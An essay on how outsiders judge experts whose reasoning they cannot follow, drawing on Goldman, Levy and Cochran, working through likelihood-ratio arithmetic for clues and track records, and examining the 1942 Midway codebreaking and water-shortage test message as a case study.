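# Why Experts Struggle to Justify Their Conclusions to Outsiders, and How Track Records and Simple Checks Stand In for the Reasons

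## Why expert reasoning is hard to pass on, and what outsiders use instead

An outsider, whom philosophers call a "novice", must judge or act on an expert's conclusion without the training to weigh the evidence for it. The novice/expert problem is how such a person can tell which experts in a field to believe. Usually the outsider defers, which means adopting the conclusion because the expert holds it, not because they have weighed the reasons for it. Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson who relies on an expert relies blindly.

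The problem is worst when an expert is willing to explain the reasons but still cannot get them across. Outsiders then look instead at the expert's track record, meaning how past judgements compared with what turned out to be true, or they look for a confirmation check. This is a test made after the expert has reached the conclusion, and anyone can read its result without following the reasoning.

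### Thick and thin problems

In the blog post *Thick and thin*, the physicist Gregory Cochran (2012) placed problems on a spectrum from thin to thick. A thin problem can be solved by a clear, usually short chain of reasoning from a few facts. Cochran's example is lightning high above a storm. A thundercloud acts as a vertical dipole, so its electric field falls off as the cube of altitude. The voltage at which air breaks down depends on air pressure, which falls off exponentially. When Cochran was explaining this to a professor, the professor drew the conclusion himself, that the curves must cross and that above that height the field is strong enough for a discharge.

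When someone reposted the piece on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the curves might cross outside the range where both approximations hold, so one would have to put in the starting values. The objection is fair, and it shows an advantage of a thin argument. A stranger who knows the mathematics but nothing about thunderclouds can find the exact step that needs more work.

Thick problems are at the other end, and people solve them by weighing a large body of evidence of mixed quality with the help of long experience in the field. Darwin spent years collecting facts about natural history. He arrived at natural selection even though some of what he read was wrong and he knew nothing about genetics. No single step in his reasoning corresponds to the crossing curves, and a sceptic who wanted to check it would have had to read much of what Darwin had read.

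The distinction is between kinds of problem, and one person can solve both. Cochran's follow-up post, *Wizard War* (2012), gives the example of R. V. Jones, a physicist in British intelligence during the Second World War. German bombers found their targets with a system of two radio beams called Knickebein, and Jones realised that the zone where the beams overlapped could be far narrower than the textbook limit on resolution suggested. That was a thin problem, while keeping an up-to-date picture of what the Germans would try next was a thick one.

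Cochran wrote about analysts who have to convince a superior who lacks the background to follow a thick analysis. "At best, they believe you because you've been right in the past," he wrote. Sometimes the analyst can find a thin way to confirm the answer after reaching it, as American naval codebreakers did when they tested their reading of a Japanese target in 1942. Cochran was guessing at why one good analyst fell from favour, which most people attribute to office politics, and he had no systematic evidence. His guess is still worth examining, because several different things can make reasoning hard to pass on.

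### Too many clues, unfamiliar weights, tacit skill

The most obvious obstacle is the number of clues. Jones personally read all the deciphered German messages about the radio beams, because he believed that the more material one person covered, the better their chance of connecting two facts. The messages piled up on his desk, but he could usually find the one he wanted in seconds because he remembered its date, which typewriter had produced it and what kind of ribbon or carbon the typist had used. His rivals in the bureaucracy saw his results, concluded that he had a secret source, and tried at least three times to get someone into his section to find it. An officer from the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park spent about a month there part-time. He told his superiors that Jones had nothing they didn't have, and that he supposed Jones got his results by thinking.

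A conclusion that rests on many clues is hard to defend in a meeting, and a little arithmetic shows why. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose an analyst has ten clues, each of which would turn up 60% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false, so that each has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the clues are independent, their ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should now be about 99.9% sure, and someone who started at 100 to 1 against should end at roughly 10 to 1 in favour.

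Now a critic goes through the list. The critic can truthfully say that each clue turns up 30% of the time anyway and that, taken alone, it moves even odds only to 2 to 1. The critic's mistake is to start again from even odds for each clue instead of carrying forward the odds from the previous ones. Even if the critic completely discredited three of the clues, the remaining seven would give odds of 128 to 1. But the critic can make the argument in ten short sentences, while the analyst needs an audience that will consider ten weak clues together.

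All of this assumes that the clues are independent. If they are connected, the ratio for each later clue has to take the earlier ones as given. It is the probability of the clue if the claim is true and the earlier clues have appeared, divided by its probability if the claim is false and they have appeared. Suppose all ten clues are reports that trace back to one informant. Once the first is in, the other nine will follow whether or not the claim is true, so each has a ratio of 1 and the total is 2, not 1,024. In a milder case, where the first clue has a ratio of 2 and each later one has a ratio of only 1.2, the total is about 10. Dependence can also raise the total, when two facts mean little separately but a lot together, but double counting is the usual danger. It is therefore much better for a critic to ask how many of the clues come from the same place than to dispute the clues one by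 one, though answering that question often takes knowledge of the field.

Besides being numerous, the clues take knowledge of the field to weigh. Small disagreements about weight compound. An outsider who puts each of the ten clues at 1.5 instead of 2 gets about 58 to 1, while an expert who puts each at 3 gets 59,049 to 1, and neither has made an error in logic. For the same reason, an expert who is slightly overconfident about each clue will be far too confident about the conclusion.

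Goldman (2001) describes the outsider's position in *Experts*, which framed most later philosophical work on the problem. He calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the outsider cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the outsider can tell. Experts' arguments contain many esoteric premises. The outsider also cannot judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and does not know the standard objections or the standard answers to them.

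Finally, some of what experts know is tacit: they use it reliably but cannot fully put it into words. The standard example is the worker who sorts day-old chicks by sex. Grundmann's *Experts*, a survey of the same question, gives the example of the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who could see the correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them. Grundmann concludes that a person can be an expert without understanding why the answers are right, and that lay mathematicians should still have deferred to Ramanujan. One can dispute whether he lacked understanding or only proofs, but in either case he could not give anyone the reasons.

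A patient expert can overcome some of these obstacles better than others. The expert could in principle list every clue, and can state the weights as numbers, though the outsider then has to take the numbers on trust. Tacit knowledge may be impossible to put into words. All three obstacles also give an excuse to people who are wrong, because a crank can say "You would have to know the field" as easily as someone like Jones, for whom it is a good answer.

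### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman considers an outsider who faces two rival experts and has to stay an outsider, for want of time or ability, until after the decision. He lists five kinds of evidence that might justify trusting one of the two more than the other:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by "meta-experts", people who judge expertise, including the ones who award degrees and licences;
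- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

The arguments can't help an outsider much directly, for the reasons already given, but Goldman thinks they can help indirectly. If one expert rebuts everything a rival offers, and the rival never rebuts anything in return, an outsider who can't assess the rebuttals may still take the pattern as a sign that the first expert knows more. Goldman admits that this is delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce the same pattern. Grundmann doubts that the pattern has any substantial weight, since a quack may debate as well as a competent scientist, or better. Grundmann seems right, at least when a debater has had reason to rehearse.

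With agreement, the trouble is the same double counting that afflicts clues. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Learning that a thousand followers agree with him tells the outsider nothing beyond what the guru's own opinion did. Blind obedience isn't required for this result. Call the experts X and Y and the claim H. Y's agreement adds weight only if

P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is false).

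If Y would agree with X equally often whether X is right or wrong, say 80% of the time, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Y's agreement does add evidence if Y runs a separate experiment, or listens to X's reasons and honestly looks for flaws in them. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since certifiers pass trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the propositions that the certifiers consider fundamental. A diploma is therefore about as reliable as the judgement of the people who issued it.

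An expert's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. This gives a reader who knows no oncology a reason to discount a favourable report from a company, though it doesn't prove the companies' researchers wrong, since companies may have picked better drugs to study. Checking interests doesn't help when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field shares a bias.

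Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of the five, but scoring an expert's past answers requires knowing the right answers, and an outsider, by definition, doesn't know them. His solution is that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only relative to a position, and positions change over time. His example is a forecast that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on a particular day in April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe will know on the day itself. An outsider who sees someone get such things right repeatedly can infer that this person has some special knowledge, without learning what it is or how it works. The same applies when a mechanic says what will fix a car and the repair works.

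This avoids all three obstacles. Nobody has to hold the clues in mind, weigh them or put a skill into words, because the outsider only checks whether the answers were right. Goldman argues that verifying a few experts can help outsiders identify many more, since those experts train other people and can vouch for still others. He does not claim that the method is always available. A juror in a civil trial, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

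### What a track record is worth in numbers

Suppose a reliable expert gets 90% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question right and a guesser gets 50%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that one is dealing with the reliable expert by 0.9/0.5, which is 1.8. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, which is 0.2. For a record of h hits and m misses the likelihood ratio is

1.8ʰ × 0.2ᵐ.

Five correct answers out of five give 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1 in favour of reliability. Four out of five give only 2.1 to 1, and three out of five favour the guesser by a little over 4 to 1. Because a single miss can change the result so much in a short record, it matters a great deal whether the outsider has seen all the answers or only the ones the expert chooses to mention.

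It also matters how the outsider came across the expert. If a thousand people guess at five such questions, about 31 of them will get all five right by luck. If a newspaper then profiles one of the 31, that person's perfect score is not 19 to 1 evidence of skill. The starting odds matter too. If only one in a hundred people who claim expertise in a field is reliable, a perfect score raises the probability that a given claimant is reliable from 1% to about 16%.

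A correct answer to a harder question is stronger evidence of expertise. Suppose a guesser would get a question right 5% of the time and the reliable expert, again, 90% of the time. One correct answer then gives 0.9/0.05, or 18 to 1, nearly as much as five correct answers to even-chance questions. Goldman makes the same point without numbers when he notes that a doctor has to pick one medicine out of tens of thousands, so a cure is unlikely to be a lucky guess. But 90% may be too high for hard questions. If a good expert would get this one right only 30% of the time, the ratio falls to 6 to 1.

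The strength of a confirmation check comes from the same division, applied to the conclusion instead of the person. If the test would come out positive 90% of the time when the conclusion is true and 5% of the time when it is false, a positive result favours the conclusion by 18 to 1. A check is more useful than a track record of about equal strength because it bears directly on the conclusion. Suppose the outsider starts at even odds on both the expert's reliability and the conclusion. After five hits in five, the outsider should be about 95% sure that the expert is reliable. But a reliable expert is still wrong one time in ten, so the expert's next answer has about an 88% chance of being right, and more hits could never raise this above 90%. A positive check, with no track record at all, raises the probability of the conclusion from 50% to about 95%.

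The weak point of a check is the 5%, the estimate of how often the result would appear if the conclusion were false. Some people can't make this estimate, even though anyone can read the result. If a sceptic can name an ordinary cause that would produce the result half the time, the 18 to 1 ratio falls to 1.8 to 1.

### Whether outsiders can apply these tests

Many fields produce few results that outsiders can check. Grundmann says the track-record method has "very tight limitations" because history, philosophy and mathematics, among others, don't make the required kind of predictions, and many scientific predictions come true in laboratories, in a form that laypeople can't read. Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers*, calls the extreme case a cognitive island. This is a domain in which only experts can evaluate experts, because non-experts have no test for expertise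 in it and it has no link to another domain that has such a test. Even perfect access to records may not be enough. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computational model in which agents could see everyone's full record. Under conditions that Huang considers plausible, choosing whom to listen to by track record made the whole community less accurate and kept it from identifying the real experts.

Levy (2024) raises a more general objection in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*). He agrees that Goldman's criteria identify reliable experts and that people use them, but he argues that using them well, in a dispute where one does not already know whom to trust, takes the expertise that outsiders lack. He argues this for each criterion in turn. A polished industry spokesman will beat an unpolished scientist in debate. Consensus counts only if the experts are suitably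 independent, but scientists have to rely on one another constantly, and judging how much reliance is too much takes inside knowledge of the field. People who deny human-caused climate change exploit this by attributing the consensus to groupthink. Both sides in a lasting dispute have credentials, and each can accuse the other of having an interest in the outcome.

Levy notes that track records are hard for outsiders to judge even with a mechanic, because they can see that the new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. On public questions, experts disagree about what happened as well as about what will happen. Researchers have estimated that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer-related deaths in OECD countries, but there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions.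 If specialists can't agree on how many people died, an outsider can't judge whose forecasts were right.

Levy compares the outsider to an epistemic trespasser, an expert in one field who passes judgement on questions in another. Philosophers generally regard such judgements as unreliable, and Levy argues that an outsider who decides which expert is right is doing the same thing with less training. He argues that people actually use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people they appoint as professors, while equally careful reasoning will lead a person who trusts other institutions to different experts.

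Grundmann's own proposal has the same problem. He thinks laypeople should treat membership of the scientific community as the mark of minimal expertise, side with the consensus within it, and withdraw their trust if they learn that the community has broken its own standards of open competition and honesty. This is sensible advice for people who already think science mostly keeps to those standards, but it offers very little to people who don't.

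The best reply to Levy starts from his concession that some records are "genuinely exoteric and easily understood". He adds that disputes with such records tend not to last, so people would mostly have used the criterion already if it were useful. This is true, but it is weaker evidence against the criterion than he suggests. If a readable record ends a dispute, that dispute is no longer one of the lasting disputes from which Levy draws his examples. The criterion will therefore look useless among those disputes however well it works elsewhere. For example, nobody argues any more about whether astronomers can forecast eclipses, and people didn't need training in astronomy to find out that they can.

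The concession also suggests a way for outsiders to test experts while a dispute is still going on. The disputes Levy describes are hard to score largely because the experts argue afterwards about what counts as success. An outsider with no training in the field can ask both experts to name in advance an observable result on which they expect to differ, and to agree on how to read it. If one of them refuses, that proves nothing, since some honest claims can't be tested early, but the outsider then knows there will be no check to rely on. Levy thinks effort should go into arrangements that make the signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability, and a forecast with terms settled in advance is a small example.

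Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, draw on Hugo Mercier's review of the psychological evidence to argue that people already give more credence to sources that have been right before in the relevant domain, much as Goldman advises, though they depart from this systematically, often along social or cultural lines. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, soften the charge of trespassing by arguing that experts can justify judging outside their own field more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they have a refined sense of how and to whom they should defer.

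The reply is incomplete because even a public track record covers only past questions, and somebody still has to judge whether the new question is similar enough. Someone who forecasts eclipses may have no particular skill with earthquakes. Levy notes that dissenters often argue that features of the present case make past success irrelevant. They are sometimes right, but an outsider will usually have to ask an expert whether they are right this time.

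## Midway, 1942: codebreakers, doubting superiors and a test message

In May 1942 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the US Pacific Fleet, had to make that kind of judgement about his own codebreakers. They told him the Japanese navy would attack Midway, a small American island base northwest of Hawaii, in early June. Nimitz had three aircraft carriers against Japan's ten, and he could not redo the work behind the forecast. He sent his carriers to Midway anyway. In the battle that began there on 4 June, Japan lost four carriers and the United States lost one.

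In the best-known part of the story, the Americans broadcast a false report that Midway was short of water, then read a Japanese message that passed the report on and used the code name for the target. NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021), a short article from the American signals intelligence agency, says that Nimitz could not commit his few ships on a hunch and that the trick supplied the confirmation. But according to the dates in Frederick Parker's *A Priceless Advantage* (1993), a monograph based on the navy's surviving message files, Nimitz and his superior in Washington had largely made up their minds before anyone sent the water message.

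### What the Hawaiian unit had to go on

Commander Joseph Rochefort, a Japanese linguist and cryptanalyst, ran the radio intelligence unit at Pearl Harbor, which the navy called Hypo. He worked closely with Edwin Layton, the fleet's intelligence officer. The two had become friends as language students in Japan, and a special telephone line connected their offices. Hypo exchanged results with OP-20-G, the navy's codebreaking office in Washington, and with a unit on Corregidor in the Philippines, whose staff moved in stages to Melbourne.

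Nearly all the messages that mattered were in one system, the Japanese navy's general-purpose code, which the Americans called JN-25. A Japanese clerk replaced words with groups from a codebook and then disguised the groups with a cipher. The Americans had to strip off the cipher and work out what each group meant. They broke through in February 1942, and by mid-April Hypo was sending out translations within six hours of the original transmission. But the translations often had gaps, and a mistake could last for months. The analysts called the light carrier *Shoho* the *Ryukaku* until a prisoner gave them the right name late in 1942, long after the ship had sunk.

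On 26 May Nimitz wrote to Admiral Ernest King, commander in chief of the US Fleet, that his people copied about 60% of the possible messages and decoded 40% of those. That comes to 24% of all possible messages. Other estimates are higher. Parker writes that within about a month of the breakthrough the navy could read every message it intercepted in this code. An account written in 1944 and published by the naval history site Station HYPO puts the code at more than 80% readable in April and May. The figures may measure different things, since an analyst can solve most of the groups in a message and still miss an important one.

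When the analysts couldn't read the messages, they studied who was calling whom, how often, and from what bearing. On 27 May the Japanese changed their cipher, and almost all new messages became unreadable. That same day Hypo still identified and located the five destroyer squadrons attached to the Japanese strike forces, and worked out which force each one supported.

Rochefort based his forecast of an attack on Midway on many messages taken together. He could show Nimitz any one of them, but very few meant much alone.

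### The dispute over "AF"

The Japanese referred to places in their messages by designators of two or three letters. Designators beginning with A stood for American places in the central and northern Pacific. R marked the area around Papua and the Solomon Islands, and D marked British and Australian places around the Indian Ocean, such as DP for Darwin. On 23 March the Corregidor unit published a list of 89 designators it had worked out, including AF for Midway. In early May Hypo explained that AK was Pearl Harbor.

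Parker gives two dates for the Corregidor unit's first identification of AF, 7 March and 13 March. The difference does not affect the argument, because on either date the identification was at least five weeks old when Washington first questioned it in late April.

Melbourne and Hawaii both agreed with Corregidor that the target was Midway. Melbourne's agreement added little independent support, because many of its analysts had been evacuated from Corregidor, and Parker thinks the two units probably shared the same database.

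OP-20-G accepted that AF had something to do with Midway. But in a letter to the navy's war planners on 23 April, it treated AF as a label for a station or command in a radio network (a communications designator) rather than for a place on the map (a geographic designator). On that reading, an order about an "AF" operation need not mean an attack on the island. Parker doesn't give OP-20-G's reasons for preferring this reading, but it was possible because the Japanese often adapted the designators to convey information about organisation as well as place.

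By mid-May, the doubts in Washington went well beyond this distinction. Some people there thought AF was Samoa, others the American West Coast, and others Hawaii itself. Rochefort later recalled that Hypo had little patience with those who rejected the Midway identification, particularly those who had the same information.

### From 8 to 20 May

On 8 May Hypo linked four Japanese carriers with battleships and cruisers from another fleet and warned that a new strike force was forming under Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo. The next day Melbourne translated an order for the force's large ships to leave port on 21 May. The target was still unclear. On 12 May Nimitz wrote that it might be Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is located. King was more worried that day about the safety of Admiral William Halsey's carriers in the South Pacific.

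A message translated on 13 May would have misled anyone who relied on it alone into preparing for an invasion of Hawaii. In it, a Japanese ship asked for a set of eight charts. OP-20-G identified seven of them, and six covered Hawaiian waters, including one of Pearl Harbor.

On 14 May King listed four operations that the Japanese might be preparing, among them an attack on the "Midway-Oahu line" in the first week of June. The same day, Layton correctly told Nimitz that Japanese forces were assembling near Saipan, but he wrongly connected them with what the Japanese called the K Campaign. This was a small plan to refuel seaplanes from a submarine at French Frigate Shoals, about 500 miles west of Oahu, and send them on to scout Pearl Harbor. OP-20-G made a larger mistake the next day, when it warned the war planners that the K Campaign was a large-scale attack on Hawaii.

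Layton's error did little harm. Hypo and Melbourne had both read the K Campaign correctly, and Nimitz had already ordered patrols of the shoals on 13 May. When the Japanese submarine arrived later in the month, its captain found an American vessel anchored in the lagoon, and the Japanese cancelled the flight.

On 15 May King's headquarters sent a message, apparently written by Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, the head of war plans, that connected the force about to leave Japan with an offensive against northeastern Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji in the second half of June. But Parker judges that by 16 May King himself and Nimitz almost totally agreed that the Japanese were targeting Midway and the Aleutian Islands off Alaska. Nimitz wrote that day that he had "a fairly good idea" of the enemy's intentions, unless the Japanese were using radio deception on a grand scale. He ordered Halsey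 back to Hawaii. On 17 May King sent out an estimate of the Midway force that named the four carriers that eventually came and allowed for a possible fifth.

Nimitz was also acting on the identification of AF by then. On 18 May Melbourne and Hawaii published translations saying the Japanese would launch their aircraft fifty miles northwest of AF. Nimitz at once hurried both his carrier forces home and moved his submarine patrols to an area fifty miles northwest of Midway, an order that made sense only if AF was Midway.

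Parker doesn't name any single message that changed Nimitz's mind between 12 and 16 May. HHHistory (2025), a popular history site, reports that an intercept on 16 May confirmed the forecast. It also says Rochefort's team needed a full day to convince one listener that four carriers were bound for Midway. This is weak evidence, but a case built from so many fragments could plausibly take a day to explain.

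Turner remained unpersuaded. Around 20 May he appears to have confronted Commander John Redman, the head of OP-20-G, a meeting Parker infers from a letter in the files. Turner complained that the analysts had confused the AF and K campaigns and misunderstood the role of the admiral commanding the Japanese Fifth Fleet, who in Turner's view merely guarded a stretch of sea. He told Redman that, unless the files held contrary evidence, analysts in Washington, Hawaii and Australia must not suggest that this admiral would command the forces gathering in the north. On this point they were "to assume that Admiral Turner's views are correct."

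The order was narrower than that phrase suggests on its own. It concerned one Japanese commander and made an exception for contrary evidence. Redman never had the chance to carry it out, which was fortunate, because Turner was wrong and the Fifth Fleet's commander did lead the northern attack. Turner had no better evidence than the analysts and was asking them to defer to him because of his position.

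### The water message

Jasper Holmes, one of Rochefort's officers, knew from his time at the University of Hawaii that Midway depended on its distilling plant for water. He also knew that an undersea cable still ran from Oahu to Midway, which the navy could use to send instructions without the Japanese overhearing. Holmes proposed using the cable to tell the island's commander to send a radio message in plain English reporting a serious breakdown of the plant. Joseph Finnegan, another of Hypo's analysts, predicted that the Japanese on Wake Island would almost certainly pick up the report and pass it to Tokyo.

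The cable went out on 18 or 19 May, and Midway sent its complaint. On 22 May Melbourne published the translation of a message in which Japanese naval intelligence reported that the AF air unit had told Pearl Harbor it had only enough water for two weeks. Melbourne's analysts added a note that they had asked Hawaii to check the message and that, if authentic, it would confirm AF as Midway. The note suggests that Melbourne didn't know about the trick, which makes the result a little stronger, because the translators weren't looking for the answer Hypo wanted.

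In his monograph, Parker introduced the episode with the words "so the story goes" and wrote that there was no direct evidence that it had happened. He had searched Nimitz's message files and war diary for May 1942, where he had good reason to expect the order to Midway or some record of the decision, and had found neither. He changed his account after a witness, Donald Showers, wrote to him. *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* explains that Showers had been a young ensign at Hypo with a desk beside Holmes's, and had heard Holmes outline the plan and Rochefort answer, "Very good, Jasper, very good."

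Showers was writing more than fifty years after the event, and his memory differs from Holmes's own book, which sets the conversation at Rochefort's desk. The discrepancy matters little because the Japanese message survives in the files from 1942, and historians need Showers mainly to establish that the water shortage was false and whose idea it was. The effect of the result is less clear. Parker writes that it ended all controversy over AF, but he also reports that the surviving records contain no response from the people in Washington who had doubted the identification. He notes that through 23 May, the day after Melbourne published, OP-20-G and the war planners still usually wrote about an "AF" operation without specifying a place.

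### What the test was worth

Nimitz's figures give a starting point for the test's likelihood ratio, since they imply that the Americans read about 24% of Japanese messages. Japanese stations might not have passed the report on, so the chance of a readable Japanese message about Midway's water was perhaps 20%. We also assume that the analysts would misread the designator in such a message 2% of the time. The 2% is a guess, and it favours the sceptic because it treats every misreading as one that produces the misleading answer.

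| Result | Chance if AF is Midway | Chance if AF is elsewhere | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message places the water shortage at AF | 19.6% | 0.4% | 49 to 1 for Midway |
| A message places it at another designator | 0.4% | 19.6% | 49 to 1 against Midway |
| No readable message | 80% | 80% | 1 to 1 |

Because the 20% cancels out of the ratio, poor coverage didn't weaken a positive result. It made the test likely to produce nothing, but silence would have been no evidence against Rochefort. But a message about water trouble at some other designator would have shown every centre that read it that his identification was wrong.

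Someone in Washington who thought there was only a 20% chance that AF was Midway should have raised that to about 92% after the test. Nimitz was already acting as if AF was Midway. If he was 90% sure on 18 May, the test should have made him 99.8% sure, which could hardly have changed what he did with his ships. The test was mostly useful to people who hadn't followed the earlier evidence or didn't trust the people who had.

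The test message could not resolve one doubt. In April, OP-20-G had held that AF was Midway's label in the radio network. Someone who held this view would also have expected a Japanese report about a message from the "AF air unit", so the likelihood ratio on that narrow dispute was close to 1 to 1. The test should instead have persuaded the people who thought AF was Samoa or the West Coast.

The test also gave no information about the date of the attack. On 25 May, according to Parker, Hypo solved the separate cipher the Japanese used for dates, and Rochefort predicted attacks on the Aleutians on 3 June and on Midway on 4 June. Nimitz adopted these dates over objections from his staff. The 1944 account published by Station HYPO puts the discovery on 14 May and describes Washington dismissing it, but the writer admits relying on his memory of stories two people had told him a year earlier.

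The water message also could not show how large the attacking force was. The analysts did not find the main body of battleships, under Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had planned the operation, until the fighting was over. On 21 May Melbourne had reported that Yamamoto would not take direct command in any particular area, and on 3 June Hypo still thought he was only marginally interested. He was at sea several hundred miles west of Midway. On 2 June the navy's intelligence office in Washington overestimated the strike force by adding a fifth carrier, which Hypo had ruled out two days earlier.

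The most serious possibility was deception. If the Japanese had been sending false orders about AF, they would still have used AF to mean Midway, and the water message would have produced the same result. The worry was reasonable, because the Americans were using false radio traffic against the Japanese. From late May, two American ships steamed around the Coral Sea and exchanged radio messages that imitated a carrier force. Japanese analysts believed the messages and told Yamamoto, who was on his way to Midway, that an American carrier force was still in the South Pacific.

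Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the American ships sent to defend Alaska, thought the intelligence about the Aleutians was a trick of this kind. Nimitz gave him the Japanese order of battle, a timetable and a warning about specific islands. Theobald left all of this out of his plans and placed his main force 400 miles south of Kodiak, in case the Japanese tried to get behind him. The Japanese attacked Dutch Harbor in the Aleutians on 3 June, the day Rochefort had predicted.

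### How Nimitz judged work he could not redo

Hypo's track record in May 1942 was mixed at best. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025) notes that Nimitz was taking advice from people who had been directly involved in the intelligence failure at Pearl Harbor. For weeks after that attack, Hypo's reports listed ship movements without interpreting them. Thomas Dyer, Rochefort's second in command, later attributed this to guilt, while Layton blamed new instructions from Nimitz that seemed to ask only for data. In February, Hypo followed the carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor as they moved through the Dutch East Indies. Layton suggested that they threatened Java and Timor, but on 19 February their aircraft struck Darwin without warning.

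Layton and Hypo had made successful predictions since then. On 2 March Layton warned of an offensive in the Hawaiian area in the week beginning 5 March, and on the night of 4 March Japanese seaplanes bombed Oahu. In late February he and Nimitz had agreed that the Japanese were planning an offensive around Port Moresby in New Guinea. On 1 May Hypo published an assessment of the Japanese forces for that offensive, which Parker calls remarkably accurate, and within days the Battle of the Coral Sea turned back the invasion.

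Two hits and two misses is a much better record for naming an enemy fleet's target than for answering yes-or-no questions, because naming the target is much harder. Suppose a good unit names the right target 60% of the time and a guesser 10%. Each hit multiplies the odds that the unit is good by 6, and each miss multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Together, two hits and two misses multiply the odds by about 7. The misses may deserve even less weight, because both came before the Americans could read much of JN-25, and by May Hypo was working with far better material.

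But the record didn't convince everyone. General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters in Australia received the same messages as Nimitz, and his staff remained sceptical. On 21 April his intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, argued that the Japanese naval build-up threatened the Australian coast and New Caledonia more than Port Moresby. Unlike MacArthur, Nimitz had Layton, who knew the codebreakers, had trained as one, and could tell him every day how firm each conclusion was. Nimitz trusted Rochefort because he already trusted Layton. This fits Levy's account of how people choose their experts, though in this case the trust was well placed.

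Nimitz also assigned Captain James Steele to review all the information that Rochefort and Layton had used and to put "the devil's argument" at every opportunity. Steele was constantly at Layton's side, but he never gave Nimitz enough reason to change the plan.

This was a better check than asking Washington for another opinion, because Steele could see the underlying evidence and his job was to find what was wrong with it. How much his failure to find a flaw proves depends on how likely he was to spot one. If he had an even chance of spotting a serious flaw, he was about twice as likely to find nothing in a sound case as in a seriously flawed one. That is useful evidence, but far weaker than the water test. Parker doesn't record what Steele argued, and he writes that Nimitz appointed Steele to placate an army general, so the appointment may have been partly for show.

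Nimitz could act without being certain, too. In the 1944 account published by Station HYPO, he asks Rochefort to respond to Washington's doubts about the date. Rochefort replies that if the fleet prepares and nobody comes, the navy may look silly but its ships will have time to refuel and return to their stations. If the fleet does not prepare and the Japanese attack, it will be Pearl Harbor again. The quotation may not be exact, but the argument needs no knowledge of codes. Call the cost of a false alarm C, the cost of being caught unprepared L, and the probability of an attack p. Preparing is worthwhile whenever

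p > C / (C + L).

If being unprepared is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Nimitz should prepare at any probability above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The weak point in this calculation is the estimate of how bad a false alarm would be. According to the same account, a mistake would have left the approaches to Australia and New Zealand unguarded, which is much worse than embarrassment.

Nimitz was also comfortable with risk. He wrote in his 1923 Naval War College thesis that great results require a corresponding degree of risk (quoted in U.S. Naval Institute's *Nimitz Way*). Parshall's *What WAS Nimitz Thinking?* (2022) reports that Nimitz was willing to fight as many as five Japanese carriers with two if the damaged carrier *Yorktown* was not ready in time. His decision is therefore a poor measure of his confidence in Rochefort, since a more cautious admiral with the same confidence might have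 kept the carriers at Pearl Harbor.

### General Emmons's objection

The general Nimitz wanted to placate was Delos Emmons, the army commander in Hawaii. In mid-May, on King's instructions, Nimitz declared a state of emergency that put all military forces in the islands under him, including the army's B-17 bombers. Emmons had not seen the intelligence and objected to a plan that defended Midway ahead of Oahu. Nimitz then began to send him reports. On 25 May, three days after Melbourne published the water message, Emmons warned Nimitz that he was relying too much on reports of what the Japanese intended. Emmons wrote that Nimitz should base his estimates on what they were capable of doing and expect land-based aircraft from the Mariana Islands to attack Oahu.

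This is a serious principle, and an outsider has particular reason to like it. An enemy can fake its intentions or change them overnight, but its capabilities change slowly, and a general can assess ships and the range of aircraft without trusting anyone's reading of a half-solved code. If the codebreakers were wrong, losing Oahu would also be much worse than losing Midway. The water test did not answer Emmons's objection, since he could accept that AF was Midway and still think it reckless to risk the fleet on a decoded plan.

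With ten carriers to Nimitz's three, the Japanese could have attacked Midway, Oahu, Fiji or the Aleutians. A commander who prepared for everything they could do would have been weak everywhere. Estimates of Japanese capabilities could also be wrong. Parker notes that some senior officers in Washington expected an all-out attack on the West Coast at any time, which no realistic view of Japanese strength supported. Nimitz's knowledge of enemy strength also came from the codebreakers. In an estimate of late May he called communications intelligence his sole source of information, so he would still have depended on Rochefort if he had planned around capabilities.

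Emmons didn't change his mind before the battle. Afterwards he apologised and gave Nimitz and his staff a very large bottle of champagne. The victory showed that this particular reading of Japanese intentions was right, but Emmons had no good way of knowing that beforehand, so it doesn't show that his rule was a bad one.

### Why Rochefort lost his post

The navy moved Rochefort out of Hypo before the end of 1942. It also turned down a recommendation that he receive the Distinguished Service Medal. The Secretary of the Navy awarded it in the mid-1980s, after Rochefort had died. Most people attribute his fall to bureaucratic rivalry. Cochran suggested that his superiors' inability to follow his reasoning also contributed, because people find it hard to keep trusting a man whose conclusions they can't check.

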